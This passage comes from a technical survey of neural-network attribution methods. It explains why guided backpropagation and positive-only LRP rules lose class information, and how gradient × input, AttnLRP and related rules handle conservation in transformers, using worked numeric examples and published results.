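The positions nevertheless contain more information than the masks. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct an image from another network's output and that network's masks, pooling positions or both. Using positions alone gave an error 36% lower than using masks alone, and adding the masks reduced it by another 15%. A trained inverse can use information that the fixed rules of a backward pass do not use.

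Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the masks and pooling positions to phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Randomising the strengths while keeping the phases leaves an image whose edges are still recognisable. The masks and positions similarly record where filters responded but not how strongly.

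Guided backpropagation uses both the stored masks and positions, but its maps still hardly depend on the class. A method can therefore lose information about the class even when it has this stored information. Other researchers had proposed that relevance rules lose class information because they lack the masks and positions, but Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation. They say that their own results for guided backpropagation agree with the reconstruction theory.

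### From random to trained networks

The theorem doesn't apply to trained networks, because their weights are neither independent nor evenly spread over all directions. Nie and colleagues argue that after training, the guided map reconstructs only part of the image. Many trained first-layer filters detect edges, so a patch without an edge may activate few of them. Later convolutional layers filter out more patches, and the guided map combines those that remain.

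Nie and colleagues looked at the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16 to explain why the map would be the same for every class. The histograms of the weights into any two of its units were almost identical, so they inferred that the guided maps for these units must be almost identical too. The map for a class combines these units' maps using only positive weights, so it would look like all of them.

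The inference from histograms is weak because two units with input weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same histogram but respond to opposite patterns. The argument holds only if the differences between units average out over the many feature-map values below them, as they do in the random case. That is plausible, but only experiments can establish it for a trained network.

One experiment measured the average distance between the maps for two randomly chosen logits over 10,000 ImageNet images. For both a trained and a random VGG-16, this distance was much larger for the true gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvnet. The gradient's large distance could come from noise alone, as in the randomisation tests, but the small distances for the other two methods confirm that their maps barely depend on the logit.

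Nie and colleagues also made an adversarial image from a panda photograph, changing its pixels by amounts too small to matter to a person. The trained VGG-16 then classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The true gradient's map changed considerably, but the guided and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same.

They took the change in the gradient as evidence of class sensitivity. But Smilkov and colleagues found that derivatives can also change sharply when the predicted class stays the same, so a random change to the image of the same size would have been a useful control. The result for guided backpropagation doesn't depend on this control. Its two maps are nearly identical, so they cannot explain why the network labeled one image an animal and the other a hat.

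The most direct evidence comes from networks with only some trained layers. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, the guided map lost more of the background. Once they had loaded the weights up to the first layer of the last convolutional block, loading the rest made almost no difference.

They then did the reverse and randomised one layer of a fully trained network:

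| Layer with random weights | Guided map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Blurry |
| First layer of the third block | Clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth block | Clean, without the background |

The guided map therefore depends on learned weights, but mostly on those in the earlier convolutional layers. This fits the corrected randomisation tests, in which randomising the last layer's weights left the map unchanged.

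### Is discarding negative signals the cause?

If the reconstruction theory is right, a method that keeps negative signals should depend more on the class than one that discards them. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, tested this on a trained VGG-16 by comparing each method with a version that lets negative signals through. For guided backpropagation, that version is the true gradient. For RectGrad, they kept a signal if its product with the activation was large in absolute value.

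They computed maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes of each image and correlated summaries of the edge directions in the two maps. They also played a pointing game on photographs containing several kinds of object, in which a map scores a hit if its highest value falls on the target object. The ordinary game uses the map for each object's own class, while a restricted version uses the map for the top class for every object. If a method's hit rate is the same in both, explaining the right class gives it no advantage.

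| Method | Correlation between classes | Hits, ordinary game | Hits, restricted game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| True gradient | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| RectGrad with negative signals | 0.72 | 59.5% | 53.8% |

Letting negative signals through lowered the correlation both times and gave the correct class a larger advantage in the pointing game. The RectGrad comparison is especially useful because its two versions are otherwise nearly the same.

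A similar change had the same effect on GradCAM, which normally adds up positive and negative contributions from different feature maps. When Khakzar and colleagues made the contributions positive before adding them, the correlation between classes rose from 0.03 to 0.69 in the last convolutional block and to 0.99 in the first. GradCAM doesn't send a modified signal down to the pixels, so this kind of reconstruction can happen wherever a method adds up image features without letting them cancel, even without a surrogate rule at the ReLUs.

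But keeping negative signals is not enough to make a map depend strongly on the class. Khakzar and colleagues observed that even the true gradient looked much the same for different classes on many images, and they did not establish why.

### What a guided map still shows

For a trained network, a guided map shows which parts of the image get through the convolutional filters, whatever class we explain. If a dog and a cat in a photograph both activate the filters, we should expect both to appear in the map for "dog". The map can show that the network suppressed the grass behind them, but not whether the cat lowered the score for "dog" or affected it at all.

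A recent measurement suggests where the filtering happens. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) fitted linear decoders to reconstruct a convolutional layer's input patches from its output. In VGG-16 and six other trained classifiers, the decoders recovered nearly all of the patches' variance at the first layer with filters larger than one pixel, but only 10% to 40% at the last such layer.

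This casts doubt on Nie and colleagues' suggestion that the first layer simply blocks patches without edges. Differences in overall brightness account for much of the variance between small patches, so a decoder could recover nearly all the variance only if the layer preserved brightness. The gradual loss in later layers fits better with the experiment on partly trained networks, where each further convolutional layer removed more of the background.

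Spiridonov and colleagues did not study guided maps, and they fitted their decoders to recover as much of the input as possible. Guided backpropagation reuses the network's own filters, so it can miss information present in a layer's output. They also compared trained layers with random ones and found that training made the input easier to recover in some architectures and harder in others, so training doesn't always make a layer discard more information.

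### Comparison with an edge detector

Nie and colleagues compared guided maps from a trained VGG-16 with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel the value of its left neighbour. The two looked much alike, except that the edge detector picked up every horizontal change in brightness, while the guided maps left out part of the background as a result of training.

Adebayo and colleagues noticed the same resemblance. They set every pixel that was not on an edge to zero and computed new maps. The guided maps for the original and altered images looked similar.

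They warn that an edge detector can also highlight features that seem relevant to the predicted class. A viewer who knows that the network predicted "bird" will notice the outline of the beak and may mistake it for the reason for the prediction, even though the edge detector doesn't use the network.

The preference for edges can hide the feature that a network uses. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, generated images of a uniform grey circle among small squares of random brightness. The class depended irregularly on the circle's brightness. For example, one class included circles with brightness 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240, on a scale that ends at 255. Their larger network classified 98.2% of new images correctly, and a network of the same design reached 97.6% when they scrambled the pixels' positions, which removes all shapes. Brightness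 alone was therefore almost enough for the task.

In the row of six pixels above, the two flat regions got the same value despite their different brightness. A guided map with this property would outline the circle but not show the brightness that determines its class. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy found that guided backpropagation was unsuitable for showing that their network used pixels far from edges. They considered changes to whole patches instead of single pixels, following the patterns that vary most across patches in the dataset. They still discarded negative signals, but the new maps highlighted the circle's interior in many images. They illustrate this with selected examples, so it is unclear how often the method works.

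### Reconstructing on purpose

Deng and colleagues accept that deconvnet and guided backpropagation recover the image instead of explaining the decision. In response, they reconstruct the input deliberately, but only from the network's output. They work down from the top, fitting an inverse for each layer that predicts the layer's input as accurately as possible from the reconstruction above it. For a fully connected layer, this is an ordinary linear regression. They report that the resulting maps change strongly with the class.

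A reconstruction computed from the output alone is appealing in theory because it cannot contain more information about the image than the output does. But Deng and colleagues adapt the reconstruction to a particular image by applying the ReLU masks from its forward pass. These masks contain information about the image that may not have reached the output, so the limit no longer applies to the final map.

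## Loss of class information in chains of positive weights

The positive-only relevance rule often produces nearly the same map whichever class we explain. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, computed LRP maps for three image classifiers and found almost identical maps even for randomly chosen classes. Sixt and colleagues (2020) traced this to the rule's repeated multiplication by matrices with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices turns almost any starting signal into the same pattern.

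### Why the signals align

At each layer, the positive-only rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix. Each column lists the fractions of one upper-layer unit's relevance that go to the units in the layer below. These fractions are never negative, and each column adds up to 1.

Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). Explaining "cat" starts with the signal (1, 0) and explaining "dog" starts with (0, 1).

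| Layers crossed | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" | Difference in each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

The difference between the signals starts as (1, −1), and the matrix turns this into (0.3, −0.3), so each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3. Both signals approach (4/7, 3/7), which the matrix leaves unchanged.

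The matrix contains only positive contributions, so the signals for "cat" and "dog" would align in the same way even if the evidence against each class were completely different. The alignment therefore doesn't require the classes to share all their evidence. Similar maps may still be legitimate if the network uses the same features for both classes, as Arras and colleagues argued.

### The theorem

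A matrix has rank 1 if all its columns are multiples of a single column c. We can write it as cγᵀ, where γ lists the multiples. Multiplying it by any signal v gives c times the number γᵀv, so v affects only the size and sign of the result.

Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices A₁A₂A₃… converges to a rank-1 matrix under these conditions:

- The matrices have a bounded size and approach a limit as the chain gets longer.
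- No column of the limit is zero.
- No two columns of the limit are orthogonal, meaning at right angles.

Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no nonzero entry in the same position. The corresponding units then pass their relevance to separate sets of units below. In the extreme case, each passes all its relevance to a single unit that the other doesn't use, and the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) never mix.

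The proof uses the largest angle between the columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of the old ones, so the new columns lie inside the cone that the old ones span. The angle therefore can't grow, and under the conditions above it shrinks to zero. In the example, the columns after one layer are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), so the first unit's share of any non-negative signal lies between 0.4 and 0.7. A second layer narrows this range to between 0.52 and 0.61, and a third to between 0.556 and 0.583.

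The matrices nearest the input come first in the product, so the early layers set the cone that contains every possible map, and each later layer narrows it. The output layer, which distinguishes the classes, has the least influence on the map's direction.

The theorem describes an infinite chain, so its importance for real networks depends on how fast the signals align. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with sizes like those of VGG-16's layers. The columns aligned exponentially fast and were equal to within floating-point precision after seven multiplications. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed the alignment only slightly.

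Convolutional layers can slow the alignment because each filter covers only a small area. A filter that covers a single position doesn't mix positions, so the signals align separately at each one. Overlapping 3 × 3 filters mix positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer.

Skip connections slow the alignment too. If half of each unit's relevance in the example bypassed the layer, each layer would multiply the difference by 0.65 instead of 0.3. About 12% of the difference would remain after five layers, but only 0.1% after 16.

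### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested 200 images on each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper classifier with skip connections) and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They first compared each method's map for the correct logit with its map for a random one. Methods whose signals align had structural similarity scores very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one VGG-16 example, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled from 0 to 1, differed by a total of less than 0.0004.

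They also introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, sent both back through the unchanged network and computed the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. The cosine is 1 if the two signals point in the same direction. They used five random vectors per image and compared the signals separately at each position of a convolutional layer.

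Apart from the basic relevance rule and DeepLIFT, every surrogate rule tested reached a cosine of at least 0.99, although the αβ rule with α = 5 aligned less strongly on VGG-16. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so two signals of equal length would still differ by 14% of that length, which could be enough to contain some information about the class. But the positive-only rule had a median cosine above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network, which leaves a difference of about 0.1%.

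This measure avoids many of the objections to randomisation tests because the model keeps its trained weights. But a low cosine doesn't prove that a map is right, since a backward pass through arbitrary matrices with mixed signs could also keep the signals apart.

Khakzar and colleagues independently found that on VGG-16, the positive-only maps for an image's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.59 for the basic rule. In their pointing game, the positive-only rule hit the target object 50.6% of the time when explaining the correct class and 50.0% when explaining the top class for every object. The basic rule's hit rate fell from 51.1% to 44.2%, so its maps did depend on the class.

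PatternAttribution aligned more slowly than the positive-only rule, but still exponentially. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must align, because the rule multiplies the weights and learned patterns entry by entry, and the known theorems about such products were not sufficient. They found that this multiplication makes one direction in each layer much stronger than the rest, and that these directions tend to match from layer to layer.

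### Why gradient × input and DeepLIFT escape

The true gradient and gradient × input keep the original signs of the network's weights, so a column can point in any direction and the results are not confined to a cone. If we change the 0.4 in the example to −0.4, the signals after five layers are about (−0.14, 0.12) and (−0.16, −0.18), almost at right angles. Negative entries remove the guarantee of alignment, but in simulations by Sixt and colleagues, chains still aligned when these entries were weak enough.

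DeepLIFT divides up the change in output relative to a reference input and can keep positive and negative contributions in separate streams. Each stream would align if propagated alone, but DeepLIFT's rule for linear layers mixes them, because a negative weight turns an increase in one unit into a decrease in the next. The positive stream at one layer combines the positive stream from above, times the positive weights, with the negative stream from above, times the negative weights.

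Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing, using only positive weights for the positive stream and only negative weights for the negative one. The negative stream then also becomes a chain of non-negative matrices, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. As they had predicted, the altered method's signals aligned, and were among the fastest to do so. The unaltered version was the only surrogate rule in their study whose signals did not align, if we count the basic relevance rule as a gradient method.

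### Guided backpropagation fails for another reason

Guided backpropagation also exceeded 0.99, but the theorem does not explain why. Guided backpropagation keeps the negative weights and discards negative signals at the ReLUs, so its backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices. Reversing the starting signal would only flip the signs of the map in a rank-1 chain, but in guided backpropagation it also changes which units let the signal through.

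Sixt and colleagues therefore treat guided backpropagation, deconvnet and RectGrad separately, in line with the reconstruction theory described earlier. Restoring negative weights might fix the positive-only rule, but it is not a remedy for guided backpropagation, which already uses them.

### Composite rules

LRP's developers had noticed the missing class information and changed how they applied the method. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes a composite strategy that uses different rules for different layers. The fully connected layers near the output use the basic rule or the ε rule, which keep the signs. The convolutional layers use the αβ rule. The layers nearest the input may use a flat rule, which divides each unit's relevance equally among its inputs.

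They measured what share of a map's positive relevance fell inside a box around the object being explained. One test used Pascal VOC, whose photographs often contain objects from several classes, and the other used ImageNet, which labels one class per image. The composite in this table uses α = 1 in the convolutional layers and no flat rule.

| Rule | Pascal VOC (CaffeNet) | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|
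| Uniform map | 0.322 | 0.547 |
| Positive-only rule | 0.403 | 0.699 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.470 | 0.710 |
| Basic rule | 0.480 | 0.632 |
| Composite | 0.539 | 0.690 |

The composite was clearly best on images that could contain several classes. On ImageNet it had no advantage by this measure, although it did better than the positive-only rule when Kohlbrenner and colleagues gave small objects more weight. The networks also differed between the datasets, so the type of photograph may not explain the whole contrast. To check that the classifiers used the objects, the researchers replaced either the object or its background with an average colour. Removing the object lowered the correct class's logit more.

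The composite also produced visibly different VGG-16 maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph, with negative scores on regions that contradicted the class. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), LRP's developers applied a composite to a network that estimates people's ages. In one photograph, baldness counted as evidence for the age groups 0–2 and over 60, and against the age group 25–32.

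Sixt and colleagues accept that the composite's VGG-16 maps respond to the upper layers, but found that this response mostly strengthens or weakens whole regions of the map. The alignment begins as soon as the signal enters the convolutional layers, so the class can no longer change the details within a region.

Two image regions with two units each are enough to show the effect. Suppose the fully connected layers send 90% of the relevance for "cat" to the left region and 80% of the relevance for "dog" to the right one. The convolutional layers then divide each region's relevance in the ratio 4:3, as in the earlier example.

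| Class | Left region | Right region |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.51, 0.39) | (0.06, 0.04) |
| Dog | (0.11, 0.09) | (0.46, 0.34) |

The map shows which region matters for each class, but the ratio within each region stays the same across classes. Negative relevance for a region would reverse its signs without changing its pattern. The box test and the age example are therefore both compatible with details that stay the same across classes. Someone could learn from the map that the head supports one class and counts against another, but not which of the head's features differ in importance between them.

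ResNet-50 benefits less because it has only one fully connected layer, and the layer before it averages each feature over all positions. In the backward pass, this average sends the same signal to every position of a 7 × 7 grid. A few 3 × 3 convolutions then mix the whole grid. Sixt and colleagues found that in this network the composite did not prevent alignment across the whole image.

More recent composites change the rule gradually. In their VGG-16 experiment, Binder and colleagues used the basic rule in the fully connected layers and lowered γ from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers. A small γ keeps most of the influence of negative weights, so this schedule should delay the alignment. However, the experiment did not measure class sensitivity.

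### Contrastive rules

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which computes one map for the chosen class and another for all other classes together. It scales both maps to the same total, subtracts the second from the first and sets negative results to zero. Gu's later overview, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), reports that contrastive LRP outperformed ordinary LRP visually and in quantitative tests.

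Subtraction works because it removes what the maps have in common. In the two-unit example, the signals for "cat" and "dog" after five layers differ by (0.0024, −0.0024). This difference has the right sign for both units, and rescaling makes it visible. But the method can only amplify the class information that is left. If the signals have aligned to the limits of the computer's precision, subtracting them leaves only rounding errors.

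With more than two units, the differences between classes can also align, because some patterns of difference shrink more slowly than others. Contrastive maps for many classes would then show the same pattern with different sizes and signs. Sixt and colleagues conclude that contrastive LRP does not solve the underlying problem.

Setting negative results to zero can also remove units that contribute to the target class. In the example, the contrastive map for "cat" is (0.0024, 0), so the second unit disappears even though it had 43% of the relevance in the original map. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) criticises contrastive LRP and a related method for this problem. Both often remove important parts of the target, and sometimes the entire object, because those pixels also contribute to other classes.

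Contrastive excitation backpropagation subtracts earlier, at the last fully connected layer. It computes the positive shares for the chosen class, computes them again with the signs of the weights reversed, and takes the difference, so units that raise the logit start with a positive signal and units that lower it start with a negative one. The remaining layers use the positive-only rule.

The two sets of shares have the same total, so the starting signal adds up to zero. The positive-only rule preserves totals, and the common pattern (4/7, 3/7) adds up to 1, so the starting signal can't contribute to that pattern. Only differences remain, and they still shrink at every layer. Sixt and colleagues expect the maps to become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

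An independent comparison supports the claim that this remedy restores class sensitivity. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) measured the correlation between each method's maps for the classes with the highest and lowest confidence. The contrastive maps depended more on the class than those of the true gradient or integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation's maps depended on it least. GradCAM and methods that hide parts of the image did well, with correlations near or below zero.

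Comparing the most and least likely classes is an easy test, though. *CASE* (2025), which introduces a newer contrastive method, compares the two most likely classes and measures how much their top 5% of features overlap. GradCAM often failed to separate them, especially on ResNet and VGG networks. The two classes may share their most important pixels, so a large overlap isn't always an error.

### Larger values of α and β

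The αβ rule passes back negative contributions when β is above zero. Their total weight is half that of the positive contributions with α = 2 and β = 1, and four fifths with α = 5 and β = 4. Sixt and colleagues found that the relevance vectors still aligned under the first setting. Under the second, they aligned less on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

The noise comes from how the rule preserves totals. A unit with relevance 1 passes on 5 in positive relevance and −4 in negative relevance, so the sum is still 1 but the absolute values add up to 9. Over many layers, the final scores can become small differences between large numbers.

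*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. Choosing a rule for its stability therefore favours the positive-only rule in deep networks, where the backward signals have more layers in which to align.

Binder and colleagues set β separately for each unit. If a unit's positive contributions add up to P and its negative ones to −N, they use β = N/(P − N). With this β, the αβ rule divides every contribution by P − N, as the basic rule does when there is no bias. They limit β to 3, so their rule differs from the basic rule only where N is more than three quarters of P, which is where the basic rule produces very large scores. Their rule should keep more class-specific detail than the positive-only rule, but it brings the maps closer to gradient × input.

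### Replies from LRP researchers

Since 2020, LRP researchers have mostly defended the method with other kinds of evidence, such as the location tests by Arras and colleagues. The arguments by Binder and colleagues concern randomised networks, so they don't apply to maps for two classes of the same trained network, but they do explain some similarities that might look like a loss of class information. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, they separated the relevance that passed through the layer from the relevance that bypassed it. The relevance that passed through changed strongly, but the relevance that bypassed the layer was larger and hardly changed. Since the logits had also stayed similar, the unchanged map was reasonable.

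Another response is to examine relevance before propagating it to the pixels. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) note that maps for a bird classifier almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the bird. They therefore compute relevance for individual filters in the upper layers and show example images for each filter.

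Four filters in one VGG-16 layer all responded to buttons or keys. For "remote control", the filters for round buttons had positive relevance and a filter for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost the opposite. The filters' activation maps looked similar, so the relevance scores added information about the class.

This fits the theorem, because relevance in an upper layer has passed through only a few matrices, so the scores can retain class information that disappears on the way to the pixels. The example doesn't show how accurately the scores predict the effect of removing a filter. In another test, Achtibat and colleagues switched off up to 20 filters that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe, and found that these filters helped the prediction but were not decisive.

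### When the loss is harmless

A map that ignores the class may still be useful if a photograph contains one object and the user only wants to locate it. The ImageNet results above show that the positive-only rule can do well in this situation. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the failure went largely unnoticed because MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet images usually contain one class of object. People could also blame the network for a strange map, since nobody knew what the correct map was.

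Sixt and colleagues give another example, in which Böhle and colleagues (2019) used LRP to explain a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The relevance was concentrated in areas that earlier research had linked to the disease, including the hippocampus, and healthy people's scans received very little relevance. According to Sixt and colleagues, local features are enough to predict the disease, and unlike a photograph of a cat and a dog, the scans don't contain conflicting evidence. The layers that combine evidence may therefore matter less for the map.

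The low relevance in healthy people is weak evidence for the map's details, because a rule that preserves totals gives low total relevance whenever the output for Alzheimer's disease is low, even if the pattern is the same for every output. The match with known brain areas is better evidence that the map highlights relevant tissue. But if the network also had an output for another form of dementia, a fully aligned map would highlight the same areas for both diseases, and a doctor could not use it to learn why the network predicted one rather than the other.

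## Holding parts of a transformer fixed: exact sums and true sensitivities

Researchers designed most of the rules described so far for image classifiers built from ReLUs. Gradient × input satisfies conservation in a ReLU network without biases, but not in a transformer, which multiplies and divides quantities that all depend on the input. The usual fix is to treat some of these quantities as constants in the backward pass. The scores then add up to the output, in some cases to within one part in ten trillion, but they no longer measure how the output responds to a small change in the input.

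We can find where conservation fails by scaling the input. If we make every input 1% larger, the output changes by about 1% of the sum of the gradient × input scores. So the scores add up to the output only if the output also grows by about 1%, as it does in a ReLU network without biases. A product of two quantities that each grow by 1% grows by about 2%, so its scores add up to twice the output. If a layer rescales its input to a fixed size, its output doesn't grow, so its scores add up to zero.

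### Products

Attention layers move information between tokens. An attention score helps determine how much one token draws on another. It is the product of a query, computed from the first token, and a key, computed from the second. When a token attends to itself, the query and key both depend on the same input.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues give an example of such a product in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. The input is X = 3, the query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5, so Q = 12, K = 15 and QK = 180. The derivative with respect to X is 4 × 15 through the query plus 12 × 5 through the key, or 120. Gradient × input is therefore 360, but setting X to zero lowers the product by only 180.

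We can restore the total by freezing the key at 15, so the signal passes back only through the query. The surrogate is then 4 × 15 = 60, and multiplying by X gives 180. Halving the signal at the product has the same effect, because half of 120 is also 60.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) proposed the halving rule in *AttnLRP*, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. They justify the rule with Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order of restoring the factors from zero. If Q is restored first, it has no effect because K is still zero, and restoring K then adds 180. In the opposite order, restoring Q adds the 180, so each factor gets 90 on average.

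The true gradient is still accurate for small changes in X. The table compares the actual drop in QK with the two estimates when we reduce X from 3.

| New value of X | Actual drop in QK | Estimate from true gradient | Estimate from halved signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.99 | 1.198 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| 1 | 160 | 240 | 120 |
| 0 | 180 | 360 | 180 |

The halved signal is exact only when the value is replaced with zero. It is more accurate than the gradient for new values below 1.5 and less accurate for values above that.

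Each gradient × input score can be correct even when the scores add up to twice the product. Suppose the query and the key come from two different tokens, both with value 3. Removing either token lowers the product by 180, and gradient × input gives each of them 180. Halving gives them 90 each, and freezing the key gives 180 to the query's token and nothing to the key's token. Both methods give the right total, but halving underestimates the effect of removing either token, and freezing the key misses the effect of removing the key's token.

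### Attention weights

The softmax function turns a token's attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted average of the tokens' values (further vectors computed from the tokens). The input therefore affects the output through both the values and the weights.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed that gradient × input breaks conservation in attention layers. The sum of the scores changes by twice the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors, multiplied by the gradient at the layer's output. They proposed treating the attention weights as constants, which makes the layer linear.

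A small example shows what this gains and loses. Two tokens have values 2 and 0, which are also their keys, and the query is 0.55. The attention scores are 1.1 and 0, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.91 | 0 | 0.41 | 2.32 |
| Frozen attention weights | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
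| AttnLRP | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Drop in output when set to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | – |

Freezing the weights gives the correct total and the correct effect of removing the first token. But it always gives the query a score of zero, because the query acts only through the weights. Setting the query to zero would make both weights ½ and lower the output to 1.

AttnLRP sends relevance through the softmax as well. It halves the relevance at each product of a weight and a value. If Rᵢ is the relevance that reaches weight sᵢ, the corresponding attention score aᵢ receives

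aᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).

In the example, 0.75 reaches the first weight, and 1.1 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.75) = 0.21 continues to the first attention score. Half of that goes to the query and half to the key. The other 0.54 goes to a bias term, so the inputs' scores no longer add up to the output. Achtibat and colleagues argue that a bias term is appropriate because the softmax gives every token an equal weight even when all the attention scores are zero.

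Forcing the scores to add up at this step can make them extremely large. If we divided the bias term's share equally, the second token's attention score would receive 0.27 even though its value is 0, and the next step divides by that value. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on a question about Mount Everest, the relevance scores reached about 10¹⁵, while those of AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4.

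### Normalisation

Transformers also rescale each token's vector at every layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, after adding a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. A simpler version, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square.

Ali and colleagues proved that gradient × input keeps only the fraction ε/(Var + ε) of the relevance that reaches LayerNorm. With a variance of 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁶, about one millionth is left. They proposed treating the divisor as a constant, which restores the total relevance.

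Suppose we divide the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and want to explain the first output, 0.6. Gradient × input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. With the length frozen at 5, the scores are 0.6 and 0. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 0.6, which matches its frozen score. But setting the second input to zero shortens the vector and raises the output by 0.4, to 1. The second input's effect on the output is therefore −0.4, which is close to its gradient × input score of −0.384 but not to its frozen score of 0.

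Achtibat and colleagues derived the frozen rule from a Taylor expansion around zero. This adds little independent support for the rule, because an expansion around the input gives almost all the relevance to the bias term.

### Gated layers

Between attention layers, transformers have MLP blocks, small networks that process each token separately. Many use the activation function Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid lies between 0 and 1 and works as a gate. Freezing the gate makes the surrogate slope sigmoid(z), and multiplying this slope by z gives exactly the function's output. AttnLRP gets the same result by passing all of the output's relevance to the function's only input, z.

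Freezing the gate can give the wrong sign for the effect of a small change. At z = −2, the gate is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. Swish falls as z increases here, with a true slope of −0.09, but the surrogate slope is 0.12.

Some models, including Llama, multiply the output of Swish by a second linear function of the input. A method can then either freeze one factor or halve the signal between the two. Edin and colleagues halve the signal at this product, at the product of query and key, and at the product of attention weights and values.

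According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of relevance propagation for transformers used special rules only inside the attention blocks. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing methods ignore positional encoding, the information about each token's position, and that this also violates conservation. Whether the scores add up to the model's output therefore depends on which parts of the model we count as inputs.

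### Does it matter which parts are fixed?

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the rules of Ali and colleagues. They replaced the input's tokens or image patches with a baseline, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area is better.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
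|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| Frozen attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| Frozen attention weights with γ rule | – | – | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP (with γ rule for images) | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |

Both sets of rules did far better than gradient × input. On images, most of the improvement came from the γ rule, which strengthens positive weights, and sending relevance through the softmax added little.

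Achtibat and colleagues also tested how often the highest-scoring token was part of the answer to a question about a text. On Flan-T5-XL, the rate was 94% for AttnLRP and 91% for frozen weights, but on Mixtral 8x7B it was 96% and 50%. Mixtral also uses a softmax to choose which parts of the network process each token, and has gated MLP blocks, so the treatment of attention weights may account for only part of AttnLRP's advantage.

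### An exact linear equivalent of a language model

If we freeze enough quantities, the whole model becomes linear for a given input. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, writes each operation as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. Stop-gradients hold the attention weights, normalisation factors and activation gates at their values from the forward pass. Automatic differentiation then produces one matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each input token, and the output is

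y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the vector that represents token i and y is the output vector that the model converts into logits. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. The method needs no training, but it does need linear layers without biases, which many open models have.

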